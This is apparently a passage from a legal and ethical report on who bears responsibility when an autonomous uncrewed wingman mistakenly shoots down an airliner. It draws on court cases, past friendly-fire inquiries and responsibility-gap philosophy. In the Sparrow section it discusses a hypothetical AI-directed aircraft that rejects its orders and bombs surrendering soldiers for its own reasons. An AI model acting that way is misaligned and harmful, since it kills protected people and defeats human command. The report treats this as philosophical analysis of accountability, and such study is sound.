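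### Why software is not a subordinate

The mission commander can be guilty for their own orders. A commander who sends wingmen with broad permission to attack into a block of airspace crossed by an airline route could be guilty of dereliction or negligent homicide, and neither charge would require a special legal doctrine.

Command responsibility is different. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Some writers have proposed it as the answer to autonomous weapons, with the wingman in the role of the subordinate. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sets out the elements that prosecutors must prove:

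1. The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime and had effective control over that person.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate had committed the crime or was about to.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

She argues that a wingman does not meet the first element, which requires effective control. Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. The ICC looks for signs such as the power to promote, discipline or investigate members of a force. These powers make sense only over people. A commander can ground a wingman or have engineers rewrite its software, but neither is punishment, and the threat of either does not deter the software.

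The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which in turn requires a guilty mind. Software can carry out the physical act of a crime, such as destroying an airliner, but it cannot intend to kill civilians. The US military's law of war manual similarly states that its rules for attacks "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves".

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. As Spadaro summarises it, they point out that a commander can withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon and limit its targets, area and time, much as with soldiers. They also argue that the criminal act itself is enough to make a commander responsible, even if whoever committed it lacked a guilty mind. If a soldier kills civilians but escapes punishment because of a mental disorder, the commander may still be guilty of failing to prevent the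 killings, so a machine's lack of a mind need not excuse its commander either.

Spadaro answers that commanders make the same decisions about all their weapons, including cruise missiles, which are not considered subordinates. She also argues that excuses such as mental disorder apply only to beings that could normally be guilty, which a machine never could be. Her answer is convincing under current law. Legislators could create a new offence of failing to control a dangerous weapon, which would apply to the same commanders without requiring anyone to pretend that a wingman had committed a crime.

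The commander is still the human pilot's superior, so command responsibility would apply if the pilot deliberately attacked airliners and the commander let it continue. But the pilot did not mean to kill civilians in any of the five versions, and if the pilot committed no crime, the commander would not be liable as a superior. In any case, the Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate article on command responsibility, so American prosecutors would probably charge the commander with dereliction of duty.

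### The officials who approved the wingman

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the Pentagon requires such reviews as a matter of policy. Gaeta, quoted by Bo, suggests that individual reviewers could be criminally responsible for a serious violation if the duty binds them as well as the state, but no clear rule extends it to them.

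Proof would also be difficult. Prosecutors would have to show that an official who approved a wingman two years before the attack knew of a specific danger or ignored a plain warning of one. The approval file would be the main evidence. If it contained a test report showing that the wingman had mistaken airliners for bombers, and the officials fielded it without any restriction, they would have a weak defense. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is a serving officer and could in principle face a court martial. The under secretaries who share the decision are civilians not subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and would be more likely to be questioned by Congress than to stand trial.

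### Suing the company

The families would find it hard to sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence, but Congress excluded claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. Another law generally protects the pilot and other federal employees from personal lawsuits over their work. The remaining potential defendant is the company that wrote the software.

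On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of people killed sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for design defects in Aegis. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

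The claim against the government failed because shooting at a supposed attacker is a combatant activity, whether or not the crew was careful, and "time of war" covers undeclared conflicts. The court thought Congress did not want troops in combat to worry about lawsuits, and it saw little sense in compensating the few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people.

The companies did not share the government's immunity, but the court held that in combat "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to those against whom the military directs force. It reasoned that letting the relatives sue the makers of Aegis would create a duty that Congress had meant to exclude. If a court applied this reasoning to the wingman, the families would lose in all five versions, however bad the software was.

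Companies also have the government contractor defence, which protects them when they build what the government told them to build. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter copilot who had drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The court created a three-part test. State law cannot hold a company liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

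1. the government had signed off on exact specifications,
2. the company built the equipment to match them, and
3. the company had told the government what risks they carried.

The defence would give a company little protection if the Air Force had specified results and left the method open. The court gave the example of an air conditioner whose buyer specifies its cooling power but not how to build it. The manufacturer can meet both the contract and an ordinary duty to make the unit safe. If the Air Force lets suppliers compete on tactics, its purchase is more like the air conditioner than the hatch. But if its officials had approved the exact rule for classifying bombers, after a warning about airliners, the defence would probably protect the company.

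Software also blurs the distinction courts draw between design and manufacturing defects in hardware. In *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1993), the Fifth Circuit considered how the defence works when someone alleges both. A manufacturing defect in an aircraft part usually means that one copy came out wrong, whereas every copy of a faulty program has the same fault. For the overnight update, it is more useful to ask whether the code did what the approved specification described, because a coding error that departed from the specification would fail the second part of the test.

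The latest ruling makes contractors easier to sue. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a former soldier, Winston Hencely, sued a contractor over a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for one of its subcontractors, and the Army found that the contractor had broken its duty to supervise him. A lower court dismissed the case because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that the exclusion for combatant activities does not itself cover contractors, and that any protection it might imply for them covers only conduct that can fairly count as the military's own.

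The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overturned broader protections for contractors in other federal appeals courts. The majority does not discuss the Iran Air case, so it is unclear whether that decision is still good law. The families of the airliner's passengers could argue that a coding error that breached the contract was the company's own conduct, because the Air Force never chose it. The company could reply that the military did choose to fire, and that Hencely was an American soldier, not someone American forces had aimed a weapon at.

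The families' argument looks reasonable in the version where a faulty update caused the attack, and weak in the others. A neutral airliner with a working transponder is also a more sympathetic case than Flight 655. The families could stress that the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the facts of that flight, which had left an airport shared with the Iranian military, flown through a combat area and failed to communicate that it was civilian.

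A trial would be awkward for the Air Force as well. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the contractor in the Bagram case would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders. A software company would do much the same, asking who set the threshold for "hostile" and who loaded the update without testing it. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law to block such suits, an option the Congressional Research Service lists.

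### When the state is responsible and nobody is guilty

A state breaks international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The 1907 Hague Convention makes a state responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces. The airliner's home country would not have to identify a guilty person or, in general, prove that anyone intended to break the law. It could argue that a careless plan, a confusing display and a rushed approval together amounted to a failure by the United States to take precautions, even if none of them was serious enough for a conviction. Where the software came from matters little here, because the Air Force chose to use it and an Air Force wingman fired the missile.

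Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for a mistaken attack if the mistake was honest and reasonable at every stage. Some argue that the state broke no rule, because the ban on attacking civilians depends on what the attacker reasonably believed. Others argue that the state should answer for the result anyway, because it does not face prison and can bear the loss better than the victims' families can. The second view is attractive as policy but hard to reconcile with rules that require reasonable precautions rather than perfect results.

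Governments often settle such claims without establishing who was legally responsible. A concurring judge in the Iran Air suit noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates while taking care not to acknowledge wrongdoing. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims and no ruling on who had broken the law. The neutral country in the invented case could hope for a similar payment, but its government would have to press the claim, because foreign courts generally give a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war.

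### The five versions compared

In the table, "negligence" means dereliction of duty, negligent homicide or involuntary manslaughter under American military law. None of the conduct listed counts as a war crime at the ICC, because nobody on the American side intended to attack civilians or was practically certain that the wingman would attack them.

| Version | Pilot | Mission commander | Approving officials | Developer | State |
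|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved track | Negligence, if the pilot ignored signs of an airliner | Little, unless orders left no time to check | Little, unless they knew the display misled pilots | Little, if the software met its specification | Responsible if the mistake was unreasonable |
| Approved area | Little, if the pilot had no reason to doubt the area | Negligence, if the commander knew of airline traffic and did not exclude it | Little, if they had restricted use near airliners | Little, if the software met its specification | Probably responsible for poor precautions |
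| Failed link | Nothing after the link failed | Negligence, if the commander expected jamming and let the permission continue | Some fault, if they ignored tests that showed this danger | Negligence suit, if the software disobeyed its lost-link setting | Probably responsible, if the jamming was foreseeable |
| Faulty update | Nothing, if nobody had warned the pilot | Negligence, if the commander skipped required tests | Some fault, if they waved the update through | Best case for a lawsuit; a crime is likely only if staff hid a known fault | Responsible if proper tests would have found the fault |
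| False signals | Nothing, if the signals would have fooled a careful pilot | Negligence, if the commander ignored warnings about decoys | Little, unless testing left out a known trick | Little, unless the contract required resistance to it | Disputed |

In the failed-link version, the pilot knows the attack is a mistake but cannot stop it, so investigators turn to whoever chose the lost-link setting. That was probably the commander or a planner, who had time to consider jamming and could have made the permission to attack expire when the link failed.

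The enemy officer in the false-signals version may be the only person in any of the five versions who meant civilians to die. International criminal law recognises indirect perpetration, which Spadaro explains as committing a crime by using another person as a tool. A court would have to decide whether tricking a pilot and a wingman qualifies. The officer's guilt would not clear an American commander who had read a warning about such decoys the day before.

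Most of the legal consequences listed would be more serious after a second mistaken attack. If the Air Force traced the airliner's loss to the update and flew the same software the next night, anyone who knew the findings would struggle to argue that another mistake was reasonable. Prosecutors could then consider manslaughter charges, and a court might convict the commander of a war crime if it accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt.

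## How mistaken attacks by aircrew were investigated and punished

American commanders have judged human flight leads and wingmen who made a mistaken attack together, but no court has yet judged a mistaken attack by an uncrewed wingman. In two of the human cases, in Iraq in 1994 and Afghanistan in 2002, investigators had to divide the blame among two pilots, the controllers in a radar aircraft and the people who planned the operation. They relied heavily on the pilots' accounts. Investigators will have no such account from an uncrewed wingman, so its designers have to decide before it flies what evidence will be available.

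Aircrew still make such mistakes. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait to apparent friendly fire. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes a video that appears to show a Kuwaiti fighter hitting one of them.

### Tarnak Farm, 2002

On the night of 17 April 2002, two F-16s of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying home from a mission over Afghanistan. Major William Umbach led, with Major Harry Schmidt as his wingman. Near Kandahar they saw flashes on the ground and took them for fire aimed at aircraft. The flashes came from Canadian soldiers training with live ammunition at the Tarnak Farm range.

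*U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports US Central Command's account of the attack. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs fighters, gave Umbach permission to pinpoint the source of the fire. Schmidt asked to shoot at it with his cannon. A controller on the AWACS told him to stand by, and later to hold fire and give more details. About four seconds after the order to hold fire, Schmidt said he was attacking in self-defence. His laser-guided bomb landed fifty seconds later, killing four soldiers and injuring eight.

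Schmidt had a duty to make sure the target was not friendly. Umbach had reminded him to "make sure it's not 'friendlies'", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. As flight lead, Umbach had to ensure that his wingman followed the rules of engagement.

Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who had jointly led the American and Canadian investigation, filed the charges, according to Scoop's *Canadian Friendly Fire Incident Charges Preferred*. Both pilots were charged with dereliction of duty, four counts of involuntary manslaughter and eight of assault. The case against Umbach included the claim that he failed to make Schmidt follow the rules. The pretrial hearing officer found enough evidence to try both men but recommended milder action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial*.

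Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who had to decide, took that advice. The U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots* reports that he reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and supported his request to retire. He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander hears the case without a trial and can impose only limited penalties. Schmidt demanded a court-martial instead. The Air Force then dropped the manslaughter and assault charges but kept the dereliction charge, according to *Indepth*, a Canadian news summary.

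A year later Schmidt changed his mind and accepted the nonjudicial process. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672, the most the procedure allowed. Schmidt could no longer fly Air Force aircraft.

The Washington Times (2004) reports that, according to Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, nobody had told Schmidt about the exercise and the AWACS crew had never given a direct order not to fire. Three combat pilots who reviewed the case thought Schmidt had acted reasonably. Carlson believed that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext to attack a target he had rashly decided was hostile. Gittins replied that if this were true, it would be murder. The penalty was much lighter than Carlson's words would suggest, but it was partly the result of a bargain. According to Gittins, Schmidt gave up his trial after the Air Force agreed to keep him on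 active duty until he could retire with 20 years' service.

The Canadian Board of Inquiry's *Final Report* also describes mistakes made before the attack. Schmidt's squadron had needlessly filtered out airspace information while planning the mission, and neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew that the range existed. Schmidt also failed to mark the target properly, so he could not report the coordinates that might have let controllers match the flashes to the exercise. Central Command treated failings in the pilots' immediate command as contributing factors but not as the cause. Those failings explain why Schmidt misread the flashes, but they don't excuse the attack, because he could have obeyed an order to hold fire without knowing about the range.

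### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying officers and officials through northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies enforced a no-fly zone. Two F-15s were searching the zone for hostile aircraft. Captain Eric Wickson led the pair, and his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, was his squadron commander.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress, reports that the F-15 pilots picked up two slow aircraft on radar, could not identify them electronically, and twice told an AWACS crew that they had unknown contacts. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the conversation.

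Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once. Wickson looked at them for three or four seconds, took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked May to confirm. May, who had looked for two or three seconds from farther away, answered "Tally two". Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

Written orders required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS with authority to stop an attack. The rule was meant to slow engagements so that commanders could check. The director of air operations had repeated it about a week before the 14 April intercept, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's order to break off an intercept. The officer on duty on 14 April heard about the intercept but did not intervene because he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon.

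The military investigated 14 officers. Five of those responsible for the AWACS mission faced dereliction charges, but only one, Captain Jim Wang, was court-martialed, and he was acquitted. Of the other 13 officers, one received nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters and three faced no action.

The Air Force charged only one of the F-15 pilots, May, with dereliction and negligent homicide, although Wickson had made the identification. Wickson testified at May's hearing under immunity. The case depended on May's words "Tally two". Two earlier inquiries had concluded that Wickson could reasonably take them as confirmation that the two helicopters were Hinds. May said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

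The hearing officer thought Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered his question, which would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The officer recommended dismissing the charges, and the Air Force dropped them. His reasoning explains why May did not have to answer Wickson, but it is less convincing as a reason for May to fire a missile at a helicopter he had not identified. May later told GAO that he and Wickson should have made another pass.

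Both pilots received letters of reprimand. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force chief of staff put critical letters in the files of seven officers. He also disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

The accident board traced the attack to a chain of failures that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters. Army helicopters and Air Force fighters operated largely apart, and the daily flight schedule listed the Black Hawks' times only "as required". GAO also reported discipline problems among F-15 pilots and a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter kill. The task force commander believed the F-15 pilots had rushed partly because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after them. Afterwards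 the military put helicopter flight times on the schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades.

### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

In the third case, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy Super Hornets for cruise missiles and launched missiles at them over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at American ships. Like a pilot supervising autonomous wingmen, the ship's captain depended on displays, data links and software to identify distant aircraft.

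The two airmen in one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's electronic identification system had failed repeatedly and that the crew on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. One Navy officer told reporters that other ships had the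 same problem with the identification system's software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis air defence system.

Investigators still held the captain responsible, because the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the group's accumulated risks. The Navy published the investigation in December 2025 but blacked out names and penalties. By then, some of the aircrew's descriptions of the incident were on social media. Investigators found that the airmen were upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

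| | Tarnak Farm, 2002 | Iraq, 1994 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 dead, 8 injured | 26 dead | One jet lost, both crew survived |
| Mistake | Took a training exercise for hostile fire | Took Black Hawks for Hinds | Took jets for cruise missiles |
| Check that might have prevented it | Obeying "hold fire" | A second pass, or a call to the command officer | Confirming that the identification system worked |
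| Flight lead or captain | Charged with manslaughter, then reprimanded | Not charged, but reprimanded and grounded | Removed from command |
| Wingman | Guilty of dereliction, fined | Charges dropped, reprimanded and grounded | None |
| Main organisational failure | Planners left out airspace information | Army and Air Force flights were poorly coordinated | Faulty equipment and little joint training |

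### Safety investigations and accident inquiries

On the day the Black Hawks were shot down, a commander opened a safety investigation, but the defence secretary replaced it with an accident investigation. The change affected what witnesses could safely say. Under the Air Force rules that GAO described in 1997, safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality and keep their statements within the safety community. They do so because the investigation is meant to find causes and prevent another accident, and often only the people involved know what happened. A pilot can then admit to having ignored a warning without giving prosecutors a confession.

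An accident investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and discipline, and discloses more to the public than a safety investigation does. If its report suggests an offence, a commander can order a preliminary inquiry. A more formal hearing then tests the charges before any court martial, as in the cases of Schmidt and May. A separate flying evaluation board can decide whether a pilot should keep flying, and its decision need not depend on whether the pilot committed an offence.

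An autonomous wingman's log has little need for the confidentiality that the Air Force promises witnesses, because its contents are the same whether it is used to prevent accidents or to prosecute someone. An engineer, by contrast, might tell a safety investigator that the team had released software despite a worrying test result, but would have good reason not to tell a prosecutor. Safety investigators and prosecutors could use the same log but keep their interviews separate.

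The investigators' independence also matters. In 1994 the Air Force barred a lawyer who had advised the accident board from working on the disciplinary cases. At Tarnak Farm, by contrast, a general who had led the investigation later filed the charges. After a wingman's mistake, the supplier might have a conflict of interest, because its engineers may be the only people able to interpret the log and may also have caused the fault.

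### What carries over to a software wingman

The organisational findings apply almost unchanged to autonomous wingmen. A planner who leaves an exercise or an airline route out of a wingman's mission data creates the same danger as the planners who left out Tarnak Farm. Software will not account for friendly troops training near a friendly base unless someone has programmed or trained it to.

May's "Tally two" could have meant that he had detected two aircraft or that he had identified them as hostile. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity in an autonomous wingman by giving it a separate message for each. They must also make sure that the wingman's confirmation adds evidence. If the pilot labels a track hostile and the wingman's software copies that label back, the pilot may believe that a second source agrees.

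Umbach's case is the closest precedent for a supervising pilot, because the Air Force punished him for failing to control an aircraft he was not flying. But he was supervising a trained officer who could understand a spoken warning and had a duty to obey it. An autonomous wingman might have no command that means "make sure they are not friendly". If it attacked after receiving a valid order to hold fire, that would be a technical failure, and the supervising pilot would be less to blame than a flight lead who tolerated an undisciplined human wingman. The comparison with Umbach is fairer if the pilot knowingly chose a mode in which the autonomous wingman could attack before an order reached it.

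In 1994, an inquiry officer thought the AWACS crew should not face negligent homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That argument would be weaker if an autonomous wingman misidentified the aircraft. Testers measure how often a wingman's software makes this error, so a controller or commander who has seen the results cannot easily call it unforeseeable.

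The military cannot discipline an autonomous wingman as it does aircrew. Engineers could correct and retest the wingman's software across the fleet, much as the Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews within six months of the Black Hawk shootdown. But a reprimand also condemns what someone did and warns others. Because the wingman has no pilot to reprimand, a commander who wants to do this after its mistake may be tempted to put too much of the blame on the pilot directing it.

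### The record an investigator would need

Missing or disputed evidence in these cases suggests what the wingman and the supervising pilot's fighter should record.

| Record | Problem in an earlier case | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Orders as sent and received | Schmidt's lawyer disputed that there had been a direct order | Every message at both ends, with acknowledgements and times |
| The pilot's display | *Gettysburg*'s crew had friendly jets labelled "unknown" | The images shown and the buttons pressed |
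| Sensor evidence | Nobody could establish why the F-15s got no friendly reply | Raw readings, sensor settings, and the identities the software considered and rejected |
| Link status | *Gettysburg*'s data link kept failing | Each failure and recovery, and any warning displayed |
| Software and model version | Faults in identification software affected many ships | The exact code, AI models and settings in use |
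| Limits in force | The F-16 pilots did not know about the range | Areas, times, target types and lost-link settings, and who chose them |

These records need a common clock, because a case can depend on the order of events, as May's depended on which of two radio calls came first. Suppose a fighter records that its pilot cancelled an attack at 12:00:05, and the wingman records a missile launch at 12:00:06. The wingman appears to have fired after the cancellation. But if the wingman's clock was two seconds fast, it launched the missile at 12:00:04, before the cancellation.

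The sensor record has to include each query, its settings and the response, as well as the software's conclusion. On the day of the Black Hawk shootdown, Wickson said that he had received a friendly reply in one identification mode. Nine days later he told the accident board that the reply had lasted only a second, and attributed it to an anomaly in his equipment. The board's president found it hard to work out how many times Wickson had queried the helicopters. The president also blamed one missing reply on a wrong code in the Black Hawks, but a later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings Wickson described, the F-15 should have displayed a reply anyway. A log of the queries and responses would have resolved most of these questions.

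Investigators can rerun software, which they cannot do with a human witness. Using the same version, settings and sensor data, they could repeat the decision and then change one fact at a time. If adding a friendly transponder reply did not change the label from "hostile", they would have found a serious fault. The repeat may differ from the original if the software makes random choices or depends on exact timing, so the log should also record those choices and the timing. An explanation that the software writes after the attack is a poor substitute for repeating the decision, because it may sound plausible without describing what determined the decision.

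The record also has to survive the loss of an aircraft. In 1994 the missile, crash and fire completely destroyed one Black Hawk's transponder and partly destroyed the other's. A wingman may also be lost, so the supervising pilot's fighter should store its own copy of the orders and reports. The wingman could also send a short summary of its evidence before each weapon launch, though jamming might block it.

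### The Pentagon's 2026 software guidance

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction makes developers and their teams "fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they write or change with AI. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

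A programmer who used AI to rewrite a wingman's rule for recognising bombers therefore could not blame the AI for a mistake in the code. But being "accountable" here does not amount to criminal or financial liability, and the published accounts of the instruction describe no specific penalties. A private supplier's liability would still depend on its contract and on the legal tests for contractors.

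The instruction also requires a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". Officials compare it to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. MeriTalk also reports that designated authorities must be able to audit and monitor how developers use approved AI services.

This record would help an investigator trace a faulty line of code to the AI tool that produced it and the data used to test it. But the model that helped write a wingman's software may differ from any model that runs on board and identifies targets, so an investigator needs to know which version of each was used, and needs a log of the flight. The instruction also requires Pentagon organisations to monitor how AI-enabled capabilities perform in use. This monitoring could reveal a rising error rate but might not preserve the evidence from a single attack.

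Public accounts of the wingmen's flights give little detail about their logs. The aircraft almost certainly record a lot of data, because Shield AI's idea of updating software overnight would make little sense if engineers could not study that day's flight. For accountability, the amount recorded matters less than whether the log includes the pilot's display, how long the Air Force keeps it, and whether investigators can read it without the supplier's help.

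The public may see little of such a log after a mistaken attack. When Schmidt sued over the release of his reprimand, a federal judge ruled that the public interest in disclosure "clearly outweighs" his privacy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A wingman has no privacy to protect, but the Air Force would have a much stronger case for keeping its log secret if it could reveal tactics and sensor performance.

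## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

Investigators could have a complete record of a mistaken attack and still find that everyone involved took reasonable care. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons will produce responsibility gaps, where a machine causes a wrong and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. If they are right, an air force may act wrongly by using such weapons, even if the weapons make few mistakes.

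### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who wrote mainly about civilian machines. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since its installation. The argument has four steps:

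1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. This includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes how the machine will behave. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as described, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
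3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither of them can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. Therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias does not think society will give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

The third step depends on when the machine learns. Engineers can train a wingman's software by trial and error on the ground and then freeze it before take-off. A frozen neural network is still hard to understand, because what it has learned is spread over numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. But testers can show it thousands of airliners and count how many it classifies as bombers. They can't reliably test a lift that keeps learning in use, because it will have changed by next week.

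The philosopher Miller (2025) similarly argues that a self-learning weapon may be predictable enough to use if it cannot learn during a mission. He lists other conditions that would help, including little firepower, a short range and no civilians nearby. A wingman carrying medium-range missiles near an airline route would fail at least the last two.

Freezing the software does not address another of Matthias's concerns, that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. Both may be true of a wingman forty miles ahead of its pilot. Matthias also remarks that if an expert could check every decision, nobody would need the machine. That is too strong for a wingman, which would be useful even if a pilot made every identification, because it also carries missiles and helps keep pilots out of danger.

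### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It knows what it is doing, and its reason might be that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His answer can be set out in five steps:

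1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot be, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon may make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot be, because orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot be, because nobody can punish it.
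5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The argument also assumes that there are no other candidates, such as a planner, a senior official or several people together.

Sparrow's first premise allows that no one may be responsible for some deaths, since accidents happen in war. He objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He argues that respect for the people killed requires their lives to matter enough for someone to accept responsibility for ending them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

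In most of the five versions of the airliner case, investigators could name someone who might have prevented the attack, such as a commander who left a permission in force after the link failed. So a supervised wingman typically does not create a responsibility gap, though it might occasionally.

Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that they do not differ from accepted weapons in this way. The reply is somewhat persuasive in the case of a wingman, since a pilot who fires a missile at a distant radar contact does not obviously show the people aboard more respect than one who sends a wingman to do it.

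The premise that programmers are not responsible is partly right. If the manufacturer has told the air force that the software confuses airliners with bombers near a coast, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to those who use it there anyway. On that view, someone is still responsible. He also compares the makers of a learning weapon to parents whose children have left home, but the comparison doesn't fit engineers who freeze a wingman's software, test it and decide each night whether to load a new version.

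The premise about commanders is the weakest when applied to a wingman, because a named person gave an order. Sparrow says that if "autonomous" means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable, using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shelling is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. A wingman that mistakes an airliner for a bomber has failed to carry out its orders correctly, whereas the aircraft in his example rejected its orders in favour of its own aims. By Sparrow's reasoning, then, today's wingmen probably fall outside his argument.

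His point about human approval is stronger. He expects approval to disappear eventually, because combat will become too fast and enemies will jam the links. Even while a person still makes the final decision, they may depend on AI for the facts. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display shows moving icons that software has labelled friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong. A pilot supervising autonomous wingmen is in much the same position. The pilot's responsibility depends on whether they had good reason to trust the label and a real chance to check it, and not only on the fact that they gave the order.

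Few writers dispute the premise about the machine. An air force could damage or destroy a wingman, but Sparrow argues that this is punishment only if the machine can suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its loss would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. As its name makes clear, the objection concerns only punishment. Bereaved families may also want an explanation, an apology or money, and a state can provide all of these without punishing anyone.

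Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same example to argue that commanders can be held responsible. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, are responsible for the killings those children committed. They also point out that it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. This reply is convincing when the person in charge knows that the child or machine isn't ready, but less so when a wingman has passed demanding tests and then makes a rare mistake.

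### Sharing responsibility

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that Sparrow was wrong to consider each candidate for responsibility separately. Armed forces already distribute responsibility along a chain of command, in which people at each level limit what those below them may do. Schulzke would treat an autonomous weapon as part of that chain and divide responsibility among its creators and the military and civilian leaders above it.

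Miller explains how several people can be responsible for one killing. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies video of the man, their commander orders a strike and the operator fires. Each person contributes one part, but all are jointly responsible for the death, not just for their own part, because they act together towards a shared end.

A wingman's software may do the work of the people who studied the video. Miller denies that software can be a partner in a joint action, because it cannot share an end with people in the required sense. So nobody in the group has identified the target, though several people have relied on the identification. He proposes redesigning people's jobs. An air force could, for example, make one engineer responsible for how well the wingman distinguishes airliners from bombers. That engineer would have a duty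 that nobody had before, and could be at fault for neglecting it.

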